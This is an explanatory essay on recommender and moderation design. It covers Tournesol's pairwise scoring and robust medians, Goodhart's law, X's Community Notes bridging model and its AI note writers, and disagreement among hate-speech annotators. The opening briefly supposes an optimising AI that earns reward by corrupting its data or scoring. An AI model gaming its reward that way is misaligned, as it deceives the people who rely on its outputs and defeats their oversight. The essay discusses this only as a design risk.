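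On YouTube, Alice would be the system that picks the videos. Ranking a feed only by engagement more or less skips Charlie's job, because it treats the clicks Erin recorded as a measure of what is desirable.

It would be risky for Bob to pass on Charlie's scores unchanged, because a capable Alice could earn high rewards by corrupting the data or the scoring instead of improving the world. Hoang wants Bob to also reward Alice for making the other parts more reliable, but admits that how to do this is an open problem.

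Tournesol takes on Charlie's job. Hoang distinguishes people's preferences from their "volitions", which are what they would prefer to prefer. Hoang thinks Charlie should work from volitions, including those of better-informed and more thoughtful versions of ourselves. Hoang also suggests that people's answers to questions probably reflect their volitions better than their behaviour does.

Ranking by what a person's wiser self would want goes further than ranking by stated preference, because nobody can ask that wiser self. Hoang treats working out what it would want as a prediction problem, but no later answer will show whether the prediction was right. He also expects people to find some of their wiser selves' views repellent. A platform could override almost any complaint from its users by claiming that their wiser selves would disagree.

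### Why there is no perfect vote

Even if Charlie knew what each person wanted, their wishes would still conflict. Suppose three people rank three videos:

- Ana puts A first, then B, then C.
- Bo puts B first, then C, then A.
- Cy puts C first, then A, then B.

Two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. These majority preferences form a cycle, so majority voting gives no ranking.

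Arrow's theorem generalises this. With three or more options, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while following any unanimous preference, comparing two options only by how people rank those two, and not letting one person dictate the result. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem shows that if a voting rule uses no chance and at least three options can win, then either one person always decides or somebody can sometimes get a result they prefer by voting insincerely.

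Hoang responds by accepting an imperfect method that avoids disasters. He favours majority judgment, in which people give each option a score and the group's score is the median. A group can also choose a different cut-off. With the 20% quantile, for example, about 80% of people would have scored a video at or above its group score, so a large minority could keep that score low.

Arrow's theorem is about rankings, so a method based on scores can escape it, but only if a 5 from John means the same as a 5 from Jane. In standard utility theory, a person's scores have no natural zero or unit, much as temperature can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit, and John's choices don't determine how to convert his scale into Jane's.

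### From a slider to a personal score

In *Tournesol* (Hoang, Faucon and colleagues, 2021), a contributor picks two YouTube videos and compares them by moving a slider. At 0 the left video is far better, at 50 they are equal, and at 100 the right one is far better. The only criterion shown by default is whether a video "should be largely recommended". Contributors can add nine others, including reliability, clarity, entertainment and whether a video encourages better habits, and can rate their confidence from 0 to 3.

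Tournesol's default question is about what other people should see, whereas Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users in their audit what they wanted for themselves. The answers can differ, since someone can sincerely recommend a lecture on climate policy to the whole country but choose to watch football themselves.

Hoang and colleagues chose comparisons because people use rating scales differently. If only very strict reviewers rate a mathematics video, it might score lower for reliability than a sloppy video rated by generous reviewers. Strictness matters much less when the same person judges both videos.

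To turn comparisons into scores, Tournesol builds on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each video a hidden score and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two videos with equal scores each win half the time, and a video 2 points ahead wins 88% of the time. Fitting the model means finding the scores that best explain the recorded choices.

The original model handles only wins and losses. Tournesol now uses a generalised version that also takes account of how far the contributor moved the slider. It rescales the position to a number r between −1 and 1, and finds the scores that minimise

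loss = Σ score² / (2σ²) + Σ [Φ(d) − r × d]

The first sum is over the videos and pulls every score towards zero, more strongly when σ is small. The second is over the comparisons, where d is the difference between the two scores. The function Φ depends on where people would place the slider for two equally good videos. If every position were equally likely, Φ(d) would be log(sinh d / d), and the average r for a difference of d would be coth d − 1/d.

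For example, a contributor who puts the slider at 80 gives r = 0.6 in favour of the right-hand video. A score difference of 2.40 would explain that exactly. With σ = 1, however, one such comparison produces a difference of only 0.73, because a single comparison has limited influence in the model. Ten identical comparisons would raise the difference to 1.84.

### Putting people on one scale

At this point each contributor has a private set of scores. Tournesol converts them to a common scale by using videos that several people have judged. Suppose Ann's scores for three videos are 1, 2 and 3, and Ben's are 10, 30 and 50. Multiplying Ben's scores by 0.05 and adding 0.5 makes them match Ann's. If Ben's score for a fourth video, which Ann has never seen, is 70, it becomes 4 on her scale.

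Real contributors disagree, so no conversion fits exactly, and Tournesol needs an estimate that a few strange or hostile accounts can't distort.

Tournesol's conversion also assumes that Ben and Ann differ only in the size of the numbers they use. Ben may instead care twenty times as much as Ann about which video people see, and there is no way to tell from the data. This assumption stops people from gaining power by exaggerating, but it gives someone with a mild opinion as much say as someone whose safety depends on the answer.

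### One contributor, one unit of force

The last step combines the converted scores into a public one. An average would be easy to manipulate, so Tournesol uses a regularised median, which can be written as the value z that minimises

z² / (2L) + Σ vᵢ × |z − xᵢ|

Here xᵢ is contributor i's score for the video and vᵢ is their voting right. Each contributor pulls z towards their own score with a force of vᵢ. The force doesn't grow with distance, so a contributor gains nothing by giving −100 instead of −10. Hoang and colleagues call this principle "one contributor, one unit force". The first term pulls z back to zero like a spring, with a force that rises by 1/L for every point that z moves, so adding a person with a voting right of 1 can change the result by at most L.

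Suppose nine honest contributors give a video 4.0, 4.6, 5.1, 5.7, 6.0, 6.2, 6.9, 7.4 and 8.1, and a hostile one gives it −100. If everyone has a voting right of 1 and L is also 1, the results are:

| Who votes | Mean | Median | Regularised median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nine honest contributors | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| The same nine and the hostile one | −4.6 | 5.85 | 4.6 |
| The hostile one alone | −100 | −100 | −1 |

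The hostile vote distorts the mean but lowers the median by only 0.15. The last row shows why the spring is needed. When a video has one voter, an ordinary median gives no protection, whereas the regularised version lets that voter move the score by only one point. But it also keeps good videos with few voters near zero, as the 5.0 in the first row suggests.

Using medians still leaves contributors some reason to vote insincerely. A contributor who honestly scores a video at 8 can't raise its median of 6 by scoring it at 20. But if they want another video to rank first, they can score this one at 0 and lower its median a little, though the method limits the effect of such a vote.

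### Fake accounts

Limiting each contributor's influence does not prevent manipulation if one person can create many accounts. In the example, ten fake accounts voting −100 would outnumber the nine honest people and pull the median down to −100. The regularised median would fall only to −1, but the video would still drop far down the ranking.

In 2021, Tournesol relied mainly on contributors' email addresses to defend against fake accounts. The team kept a list of trusted domains where it judged that an attacker would struggle to create many accounts, such as those of the Swiss university EPFL, the World Health Organization and Reporters Without Borders. The list left out Gmail and personal websites. Hoang and colleagues acknowledged that this approach excluded most potential contributors and still didn't rule out fake accounts.

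The project has since added a way for contributors to extend trust to another account by vouching that it belongs to a real person who has no other account. An algorithm uses these vouches and the email domains to assign voting rights. The system still computes personal scores, converts them to one scale and takes the median. The team has published the software as Solidago, a set of separate modules.

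Contributors can keep their judgements private. A comparison enters the public dataset only if the contributor has marked both videos as public. This protects people who would be in danger if they publicly criticised a government's video. Private comparisons still count towards the scores, so outsiders can't fully recompute the ranking from the public data.

### When preferring a video lowers its score

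Contributors presumably expect that saying they prefer a video will help its ranking. Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues (2025) show in *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* that it doesn't always do so, even in a very simple model.

Suppose a system scores videos only by their features, and one feature is how technical a video is. Video A has a level of 1, video B has 2, and video C has 0. A contributor compares A with B and moves the slider all the way towards A. The system can fit this comparison only by giving the feature a negative weight, as if the contributor disliked technical videos. With the same settings as in the slider example, A's score falls from 0 to −0.76 and B's to −1.51. C stays at 0 and now ranks above A, although the contributor's only comparison favored A.

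People who notice this may stop contributing or start answering tactically. Researchers have found the same fault in language models, where training on a comparison that favors one answer can make the model less likely to produce that answer.

The generalised Bradley-Terry model doesn't have this problem, because each video has its own score. But for the same reason it can't estimate a score for a video that nobody has compared, and gives it zero. Fageot and colleagues looked for models that can generalise to new videos and still guarantee that preferring a video never lowers its score. They proved that a model can do both if each video's score is the sum of a part shared by its whole channel and a part of its own. In simulations with 20 items, grouping the items this way greatly reduced the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy.

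The guarantee covers only moving an existing answer further towards a video, or adding a new comparison with the slider at the extreme. A new comparison that mildly favours a video can still reduce that video's lead. If A's score is already 2.4 points above B's, the model predicts a slider position of about 80 in A's favour, so an answer of 60 brings the two scores closer together. This is reasonable, since the contributor has said that A is only slightly better.

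Adding features can also break the guarantee. Fageot and colleagues found that two sets of features can each be safe alone but unsafe together, so a team that has proved its channel model safe would need a new proof before adding features such as topics. Channel scores also have a practical weakness, since a channel could build a good reputation with careful videos and then use it to promote a misleading one until contributors had judged that video.

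### Adding ratings

Comparing two videos takes more effort than pressing a like button. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) proposes using both comparisons and ratings such as likes. Its model, SCoRa, treats a rating as a comparison between the video and an imaginary one of middling quality. SCoRa learns the imaginary video's score from the data, which puts ratings and comparisons on the same scale.

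Combining ratings with comparisons had no advantage when the researchers picked 100 simulated items at random for rating or comparison, and a comparison used as much of the budget as a rating. Combining them helped when the researchers changed the task to resemble a recommender's. In that version, errors about the best items mattered most, a comparison used eight times as much of the budget as a rating, and the system used early ratings to choose promising items for comparison. With the largest budget and items grouped into five clusters, a correlation weighted towards the best items rose from about 0.6 with either method alone to more than 0.9 with both. Any split that gave each method at least 10% of the budget worked about equally well.

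The explanation is intuitive. Ratings quickly separate good items from bad ones but are poor at separating good from excellent, which comparisons among the top items can do. The size of the gain is less convincing. A tenth of the largest budget covers 10,000 ratings, or 100 per item, and each one adds new information. A real person who rates the same video a hundred times adds very little after the first rating, and the researchers call repeated independent ratings by one user unrealistic.

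### Heavy tails and Goodhart's law

Tournesol's scores are still a proxy, so Goodhart's law applies to them as it does to watch time. The theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explained what can happen when a proxy leaves out something people value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, consider a proxy that is merely inaccurate:

measure = goal + error

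In most of their cases the error is independent of the goal, so the measure and the goal are correlated over all items. But a recommender shows only the items with the highest measure. How the measure relates to the goal among these items depends on the tail of the error, meaning how often very large errors occur. The tail is thin for a bell curve but heavy for a power law, under which errors many times the usual size are rare but not negligible.

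| Goal | Error | As selection gets stricter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bell curve | Bell curve | The goal keeps rising, though its correlation with the measure slowly fades |
| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential | The goal rises, then levels off |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law | The goal rises, then falls back to the average of all items |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | The measure becomes an excellent guide |
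| Power law | Power law with a much thicker tail | The correlation eventually turns negative |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless and strong when it does harm. The third row is a strong case. If a video's true value can't exceed 1, a measured score of 50 must be almost entirely error. A worthless video is about as likely to have such an error as an excellent one, so picking the very top scorers is no better than picking at random.

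The correlation turns negative for a related reason. When errors follow a power law, the larger the error a video needs to pass a threshold, the further its score exceeds that threshold on average. If the probability density of errors falls as the fifth power of their size, videos worth 1 need an error of at least 3 to pass a threshold of 4, and those that pass have an average score of 5. Videos worth 0 need an error of at least 4, and those that pass average 5.33. Among the videos that pass, the worse ones therefore tend to have higher scores.

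Results can be much worse if the error depends on the goal. For instance, most conspiracy videos might flop while a few become enormous hits. If the error has the heaviest tails for the worst items, stricter selection can lower the expected value of the goal without limit, even when the error averages zero at every level of quality.

The paper derives a rough limit on how selective a system can safely be when errors have heavy tails. If the measure and the goal have correlation ρ, the smallest fraction of candidates the system can safely select is about √(1/ρ² − 1). This is 48% for a correlation of 0.9 and 14% for 0.99, and it falls to 1% only at 0.99995. Below 0.71 the formula gives more than 100%, so no selection would be safe. Facebook narrows more than a thousand candidates to the few posts a person reads, using predictions whose correlation with their goals is far below 0.99995.

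Ranking isn't that hopeless, since people usually prefer ranked feeds to random posts, and the formula doesn't apply to every kind of error. In one of the paper's examples, where the goal also followed a power law, the reversal came only at about the top one in four million. Strict selection would therefore be safer if a few videos really are far better than the rest, and Fageot and colleagues mention that earlier work on video recommendation found large differences among the top items.

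El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender whose user gradually comes to want whatever they have been shown. The designers' test underestimated this effect by a factor of ten. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the test score had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's real satisfaction. Yet the algorithm with the best test score gave the user 986 points of satisfaction, while the best available would have given 56,539. Part of this gap comes from the simulation's scoring, which gives 100,000 points for a perfectly matched recommendation and far fewer for a near miss. The researchers don't present the simulation as compelling evidence about real platforms.

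A theoretical reason to prefer Tournesol's median to a mean is that no contributor can move a score by more than a fixed amount, so a lone fanatic or attacker can't produce a huge error. But the median doesn't protect against a mistake that most contributors share.

### Who the contributors are

Tournesol's contributors are volunteers, who probably care more than most people about the quality of information. As with satisfaction surveys, this self-selection can skew the results, and no robust method can detect the skew because every vote is sincere. Tournesol asks contributors about their background and expertise, so it could reweight their votes much as platforms reweight survey answers. This would work only if enough members of under-represented groups join.

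Tournesol's aims favour different groups of contributors. Hoang and colleagues wrote that they wanted to strengthen "intermediate bodies", such as journalists, teachers and public health officials, whose role in judging information has been taken over by platforms. Having many contributors with university addresses helps with that aim. But Tournesol also presents itself as a project for citizens, and a ranking by experts has a different claim to authority from one by the public. VentureBeat's *Researchers turn to crowdsourcing for better YouTube recommendations* reported plans to show how groups such as journalists and subject experts had voted, which would at least let readers see whose judgement they were getting.

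Tournesol is also small. Its Firefox extension, which adds its recommendations to the YouTube home page even for people without an account, had 1,968 users in December 2025 and 1,707 in May 2026, a fall of 13%. On the extension's page, Tournesol was appealing for "a very large panel of citizens" in May. These figures exclude the Chrome version, and people can use the extension without contributing comparisons. The project was still active in 2026, when Hoang wrote *The addictive design of social media under fire from regulators* as its executive director.

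A small group can produce a good list of recommended videos, much as magazine editors choose articles, but covering YouTube is much harder. Someone who has seen neither of two 15-minute videos needs half an hour to compare them, and YouTube can collect thousands of clicks in that time. Channel scores and ratings would help contributors cover more videos, but a new video about today's news needs a score within hours, before many contributors can watch it.

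## Community Notes and ranking by agreement across opposed groups

Tournesol's median stops one contributor from moving a score very far, but a large group of like-minded contributors can still determine the score. X designed Community Notes, its fact-checking system, to prevent that. Volunteers write short notes that correct a post or add context, and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note under the post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, an approach researchers call bridging.

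Twitter launched Community Notes in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch. The pilot picked the notes with the most "helpful" votes, and contributors began to rate along party lines (Mohammadi et al., 2026, Journal of Quantitative Description). Twitter then replaced the vote count with a bridging algorithm, which X still uses.

### How a note gets its score

Contributors rate a note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and the system records this as 1, 0.5 or 0. It then fits a model that predicts every rating:

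predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

Leniency is a rater's tendency to give good ratings to everything. A viewpoint is a single number, positive or negative. If the rater's and the note's viewpoints have the same sign, their product is positive and the model predicts a better rating.

The system infers which side each rater is on from the ratings alone, without data on anyone's politics. It calculates the numbers that best predict the ratings, and if two people agree on which of hundreds of notes are helpful, placing them on the same side makes the predictions more accurate. X repeats this every hour for about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters, according to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026).

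To appear under a post, a note must have a helpfulness term of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5. The viewpoint limit keeps out very one-sided notes. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) explains that a note whose helpfulness is −0.08 or lower gets the status "not helpful". Notes in between get the status "needs more ratings", and ordinary users don't see them.

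Here is an example with made-up ratings. It assumes that left-wing raters have a viewpoint of −1 and right-wing raters +1, that all raters are equally lenient, and that the overall mean is 0.3.

| | Note A | Note B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left-wing raters who found it helpful | 76 of 80 | 38 of 50 |
| Right-wing raters who found it helpful | 2 of 20 | 37 of 50 |
| **Total approval** | **78%** | **75%** |
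| Average of the two sides' approval | 52.5% | 75% |
| Note's viewpoint | −0.43 | −0.01 |
| **Note's helpfulness** | **0.20** | **0.41** |

Note A has more approval in total, but X would show only note B. The viewpoint term accounts for most of A's approval, so A's helpfulness term is small. With raters at −1 and +1, the helpfulness term is roughly the average of the two sides' approval rates minus the overall mean, regardless of how many raters each side has. If ten times as many left-wing raters rated note A and approved of it at the same rate, its total approval would rise to 93%, but its helpfulness would rise only to 0.21.

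### Why ten ratings matter

The helpfulness terms in the table are a little lower than the simple average would give, because the model penalises large values. Laprevotte calculates that the penalty works like nine extra ratings from people who saw no merit in the note. If r is the average part of a rating that the mean, leniency and viewpoints leave unexplained, a note with k ratings passes when

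r ≥ 0.40 × (1 + 8.97 / k)

With 100 ratings, r must be at least 0.44, and with ten, at least 0.76. With five, it would have to be 1.12, which is more than the whole rating scale. This is consistent with *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), in which X staff report an effective minimum of ten ratings.

The penalty protects against notes that only a handful of friends have rated, but it can also make a favourable rating count against a note. Suppose the model expects a lenient rater to give a note 0.7 before it accounts for the note's helpfulness, and the rater gives it a 1. The unexplained 0.3 is below 0.40, so the rating slightly lowers the note's helpfulness score. Fageot and colleagues found a similar fault in models that learn from comparisons of videos.

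### Safeguards X has added

X has built several checks around this model. According to documentation from March 2025, X holds every note for at least 30 minutes after it qualifies, to collect more ratings. If a separate model predicts that the note will lose its status, the wait can last up to 180 minutes. Its inputs include how the ratings divide by viewpoint and whether they arrived in bursts.

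X (2025) also sets a higher bar for a note if surprisingly many people call it incorrect when the system would not have expected them to. Other checks look for groups of accounts that rate together, according to *Gaming Consensus* (2026). X locks a note's status two weeks after it is written. Since late 2025, a second scoring model has also been able to approve notes with fewer ratings, after the main model has evaluated them.

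### What a note does to a post

The evidence that notes reduce sharing is good. Slaughter and colleagues compared each post that received a note with similar posts that had none, and found that reposts fell by 46% after the note appeared. Chuai and colleagues estimated that notes reduced spread by 62% on average and roughly doubled the odds of the author deleting the post. Miller and colleagues cite both studies, along with one that found 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be entirely accurate.

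People also seem to trust notes. Drolsbach and colleagues found that people trusted notes more than generic warnings that a post is misleading, because notes explain what is wrong. In a 2022 survey, Twitter found that supporters of different parties did not differ significantly in how informative they thought the notes were.

Delays limit how much notes can reduce engagement. Laprevotte reports that notes appear 26 hours after the post on average, when roughly 80% of its engagement has usually already happened. If that share holds for reposts, a note that cuts the remaining reposts by 46% reduces the total by about 9%, and one that cuts them by 62% reduces it by about 12%. This may be why a study of the programme's gradual roll-out found only limited reductions in overall engagement with misinformation.

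Musk said in July 2026 that X would message people about posts that receive a note (Campbell, 2026, *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts*). That could help with the 80%, though someone who has already reposted a false claim may not delete it.

### Why most notes never appear

X shows only about 9% of the notes that people propose. Some of the rest are bad or unnecessary, but many get too few ratings. Laprevotte rebuilt X's main model and found 529,847 notes that had failed only on helpfulness. A third of them would have passed if they had received more ratings of the same quality. Among the older notes in that third, 44% received no ratings from established raters after their first day.

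Laprevotte proposes showing a note once its ratings are at least as strong as those of several notes X has already shown, judged on eight measures that include support and opposition on each side. In a replay of X's data from November 2025 to August 2026, this rule would have shown 35,945 extra notes, and sampled raters liked them about as much as the notes that only X's system showed. But it missed a quarter of the notes X did show, and for notes that both systems chose, it was typically only 0.9 hours faster, so most of the delay would remain.

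More ratings won't get a note shown if the two sides really disagree about it. In the example above, a note that every left-wing rater found helpful would still need approval from about 40% of right-wing raters, which corrections of political claims often can't get. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, analysed 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings, using data on political positions in 13 countries. The algorithm identified notes with support from both sides, but it systematically left polarising posts without notes. Notes about recent elections in the United States, Britain, France and Germany fared worse than other notes.

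In June 2026, posts on X falsely said that Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, had received none of the 24,000 votes in one batch of ballots. Anyone could check this, and contributors wrote about fifty notes correcting it. None appeared, because raters could not agree even on verifiable facts, according to *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*. In October, eNCA's *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reported that the vast majority of false claims about the midterm elections, including some that Musk had promoted, had no note.

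X could require less agreement before showing notes about elections, but people may trust notes partly because the notes rarely favor one side. ISD's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) calls this a paradox of consensus, since showing more notes on controversial subjects could erode trust in all of them. That seems plausible, though nobody has tested it by showing people more contested notes.

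### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025 X has let outsiders connect AI systems that propose notes. The Community Writer, by far the largest of these systems, belongs to X's own team and uses versions of Grok. People still do all the rating that decides whether a note appears. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, report that in June 2026 the Community Writer proposed 41% of all notes and wrote 52% of those X showed, while using only 22% of the ratings. The number of notes shown per day rose by 86% in the programme's first year.

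The Community Writer processes posts that users have asked about. One model predicts whether a post is likely to end up with a displayed note, and in June it passed only 17% of the posts in the largest group. Two versions of Grok research the posts that pass and draft notes, and further models reject weak drafts. After submitting a note, the system monitors its ratings and can delete it if it is failing after as few as three ratings.

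X also limits how many notes an AI writer may submit, based on its hit rate. The hit rate is the writer's helpful notes minus its unhelpful ones, as a share of all its notes. A writer with a 10% hit rate may submit 50 notes a day, and one with a 20% hit rate may submit 500.

This saves raters' time, but it also gives AI writers a reason to avoid posts the two sides won't agree on. A writer that needs a high hit rate does better to check a fake shark photo than a false claim about vote counting. Miller and colleagues don't report whether the Community Writer neglects political claims. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026) describes building an independent AI writer for election rumours and reports that X itself ran the six AI writers that dominate the system.

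### Meta's version

In 2025, Meta adopted X's open-source algorithm for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and ended its fact-checking programme in the United States. According to Meta's *Community Notes*, updated in September 2026, its notes feature is fully running only there. Meta is testing the feature in 16 Latin American countries, where people can sign up to contribute but Meta doesn't yet publish notes.

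A contributor must rate ten notes before their ratings count. If a post's author disputes a note, different contributors review it. Contributors also decide whether to copy a note onto near-identical posts. A note doesn't reduce a post's reach, unlike the demotions Facebook used to apply to likely hoaxes. Meta notifies some people who shared or commented on a post before it received a note.

Meta shows an even smaller share of notes than X, about 6% by the figure Laprevotte cites. Outsiders can't investigate why because Meta doesn't publish its version of the code. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, has advised the company to consider conditions in each country before expanding the program. Notes work best where contributors are active and have independent media to cite, and a government that punishes critics can deprive the system of both.

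### Ranking a whole feed by agreement

Community Notes uses bridging to decide whether to add a label. In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) proposed using it much more widely, including to rank feeds. They want systems that increase understanding and trust across divides, without expecting people to stop disagreeing. They see ranking as a way to allocate attention, so a feed could reward whoever earns approval from both sides instead of whoever provokes the most reactions.

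A simple bridging score would be a post's approval rate on whichever side likes it less. Suppose 30% of left-wing users and 2% of right-wing users would like one post, and 12% of each group would like another. If the two sides are equal in size, ranking by total likes puts the first post ahead, 16% to 12%, while the bridging score puts the second ahead, 12% to 2%.

The closest thing to a trial of this kind of ranking is Diverse Approval, which Stray and colleagues used to replace political and social posts with ones that a language model predicted would appeal to both parties. According to *Experiment Launched! Project Midpoint Update*, the replacements came from about 1,100 Facebook pages, 1,600 Twitter accounts and 29 Reddit forums, and made up at most 15% of the feed.

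In the experiment, the ranker that favoured posts predicted to win approval from both sides didn't significantly reduce polarisation. People also spent less time on X with this ranker, whereas the other four seemed to increase the time they spent. Posts that both sides approve of may be a little dull, but the drop could also be explained entirely by the replacement posts not being personalised. The experiment used a model's predictions of approval and changed only a small part of the feed, so ranking a whole feed by the real reactions of opposed groups remains untested.

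Agreement across opposed groups would also be a strange basis for ranking most posts. A photo of a friend's new baby, for example, doesn't need support from both parties. Diverse Approval avoided this problem by leaving personal posts alone, but a platform that did the same would need a classifier to identify political posts.

### What agreement leaves out

Two opposed groups can agree on something false, especially if neither knows much about it. The accuracy of the vaccine notes is reassuring, but contributors could cite medical research on that subject. *Community Notes* (2025) points out that bridging also can't correct for posts that contributors never look at. If nobody writes a note about a false claim in Tagalog, the two sides have no note to rate.

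The algorithm also identifies the two opposing sides, by learning the division that best explains past ratings. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that this division matched the main political divide in the countries they studied. Learning the sides from ratings is better than having X's staff assign people to them, and it adapts to places where left and right mean something different. But according to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X gives each rater only one viewpoint number "to avoid overfitting". In a country divided by both class and religion, a note could gain support from rich and poor while one religious group rejected it.

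Small minorities have the same problem everywhere. Suppose members of a religious group make up 4% of raters on the left and 4% on the right, and a note corrects a false claim about their beliefs. Every member finds the note helpful, but only 60% of other raters do. With the same overall mean as before, the note's helpfulness is about 0.32, compared with 0.30 without the group's ratings, and X doesn't show it. A political party with 4% support on each side would have just as little influence, while the main left-wing and right-wing camps can each block a note.

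*Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) found that a small share of contributors submits a disproportionate share of the ratings, and that these people are much more polarised than contributors as a whole. In simulations with X's code, changing who was in the pool of raters often changed which notes appeared.

Organised groups can exploit this by coordinating their accounts to imitate agreement between opposed sides or to suppress a deserving note. Some do so openly. Columbia Journalism Review describes a case in which an account called Shadow of Ezra posted a false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy, and a note on the post reached helpful status within about three hours. The account then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram followers to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later the note lost that status. The appeal may not have been the cause, since notes often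 lose their status without any campaign, but the journalists found at least twenty more similar appeals from this Telegram channel and one other.

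## Hate speech labels when annotators disagree

Community Notes can leave a post alone when the two sides don't agree on a note. A platform deciding whether a post is hate speech has no such neutral option, because leaving the post up favours the people who see nothing wrong with it. This makes hate speech a good test for methods that learn from human judgement. Platforms make a huge number of these decisions, mostly with classifiers trained on labels from people paid or asked to judge posts (annotators). A wrong decision can silence someone or expose someone to abuse, and reasonable people often disagree about which decision is wrong.

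In one collection of about 24,000 tweets, 5% were labeled hate speech by a majority of their annotators, but only 1.3% by all of them, according to *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021). Moderators of a popular Reddit forum disagreed with each other on 29% of removed posts, so experience doesn't remove the problem. In another study, giving annotators a definition of hate speech did little to improve their agreement, though a platform's written policy can be far more detailed.

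### One comment, three answers

Suppose someone comments under a local news story, "Another pub gone, another mosque opened. Funny how that works." One reader takes this as a grumble about pubs and another as an insinuation about Muslims. Ten annotators rate the comment from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). The four Muslim annotators give it 2, 3, 3 and 4, and the other six give it 0. The platform demotes comments that score at least 1 and removes those that score at least 2.

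| Method | Result | What the platform does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | 6 of 10 say "not toxic" | Leaves it alone |
| Average of all ten | 1.2 | Demotes it |
| Average of a panel of the four Muslim annotators and two others | 2.0 | Removes it |

The majority vote does not reflect how strongly the four objected. The average does, but it would also be 1.2 if eight people had rated the comment 1 and two had rated it 2, meaning that everyone found it mildly toxic. The panel gives more weight to the people the comment is about, but someone had to choose its members. The voting theorems behind Tournesol's design suggest that a better formula would not remove the need for such choices.

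Most toxicity classifiers learn from majority votes, which discard the ratings of annotators in the minority. Training on the individual ratings doesn't solve this problem if the model still makes one prediction per comment, because it usually does best by predicting the view of the largest group.

### Dialect and beliefs

Some labels reflect a misunderstanding of the text. Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector, rated "I saw him yesterday" 6% toxic and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95% toxic. The second sentence is in African American English, and speakers of that dialect understand it as harmless.

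Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a classifier on 24,783 labelled tweets. Among tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, it wrongly flagged 46.3% of those in African American English, compared with 9.0% of those in English more typical of white users. A team that checked only overall accuracy would have missed this problem, because accuracy was higher for African American English, at 94.3% compared with 87.5%. This is probably because annotators had labelled most of the tweets in African American English offensive, so a classifier that did the same usually matched their labels.

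A second collection showed a similar gap. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found racial bias in all five Twitter collections it tested.

Giving annotators context reduces the problem. When Sap and colleagues asked annotators whether tweets in the dialect could offend anyone, they answered "yes" 42.5% of the time. This fell to 33.1% when annotators were told which dialect a tweet was in, and to 30.1% when they had to consider the author's likely race. Some annotators may have been trying not to seem prejudiced, but the drop suggests that missing information partly explains the original labels.

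Annotators' ratings also vary with their beliefs. For *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), 641 Americans answered questions about their attitudes and rated 15 posts, five of which expressed prejudice against Black people. Annotators who endorsed racist beliefs more strongly found these five posts less racist (a correlation of −0.574), and those who thought hate speech more harmful found them more racist (0.528). Annotators' own race made less difference. Black annotators rated the posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness and white annotators 3.59, and the two groups didn't differ significantly on how racist the posts were.

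The first correlation is partly circular. The scale for racist beliefs measures denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities, and one of the posts read, "Where is white history month?" Someone who shares that resentment is unlikely to call the post racist. But this is also the practical problem, because a labelling job without questions about beliefs will mix these annotators with everyone else.

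In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post, as in an ordinary labelling job. Conservative annotators rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist, while annotators' race again had no detectable effect on their ratings of these posts. Telling all annotators about the dialect might therefore do more to correct the labels than hiring more Black annotators.

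### Correcting the score for disagreement

Toxicity classifiers do very well on standard tests. The best published model for Jigsaw's collection of 1.8 million comments had a ROC AUC of 0.95. ROC AUC is the probability that the model scores a random toxic comment higher than a random non-toxic one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Mitchell Gordon told Stanford HAI that such scores lead some people to treat the models as "a sort of black box".

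The standard test of a classifier treats the majority label as the truth. Gordon and colleagues instead measured how well a classifier agrees with individual annotators. Annotators also contradict themselves, so the researchers compared each prediction with an annotator's "primary label", the one that person would give most often if they judged the comment many times without remembering their earlier answers.

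The correction starts with comments that the same person labelled twice. If people depart from their primary label with probability p, their two answers will differ with probability

r = 2p(1 − p)

Among comments that 55–60% of annotators called toxic, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, so p is about 17.6%. The next step removes the expected slips from the observed split:

corrected share = (observed share − p) / (1 − 2p)

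With this value of p, a 60–40 split becomes about 65–35. Finally, the method draws ten labels per comment from the corrected split and tests the classifier against all ten. If people made mistakes equally often on the mosque comment, a classifier that left it up would still disagree with about 35% of those people.

The table gives results for a real classifier and for an imaginary one that always predicts the majority label. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are toxic, and recall is the share of toxic comments that the classifier flags.

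| | Standard test | After correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect majority predictor, ROC AUC | 1.00 | 0.73 |
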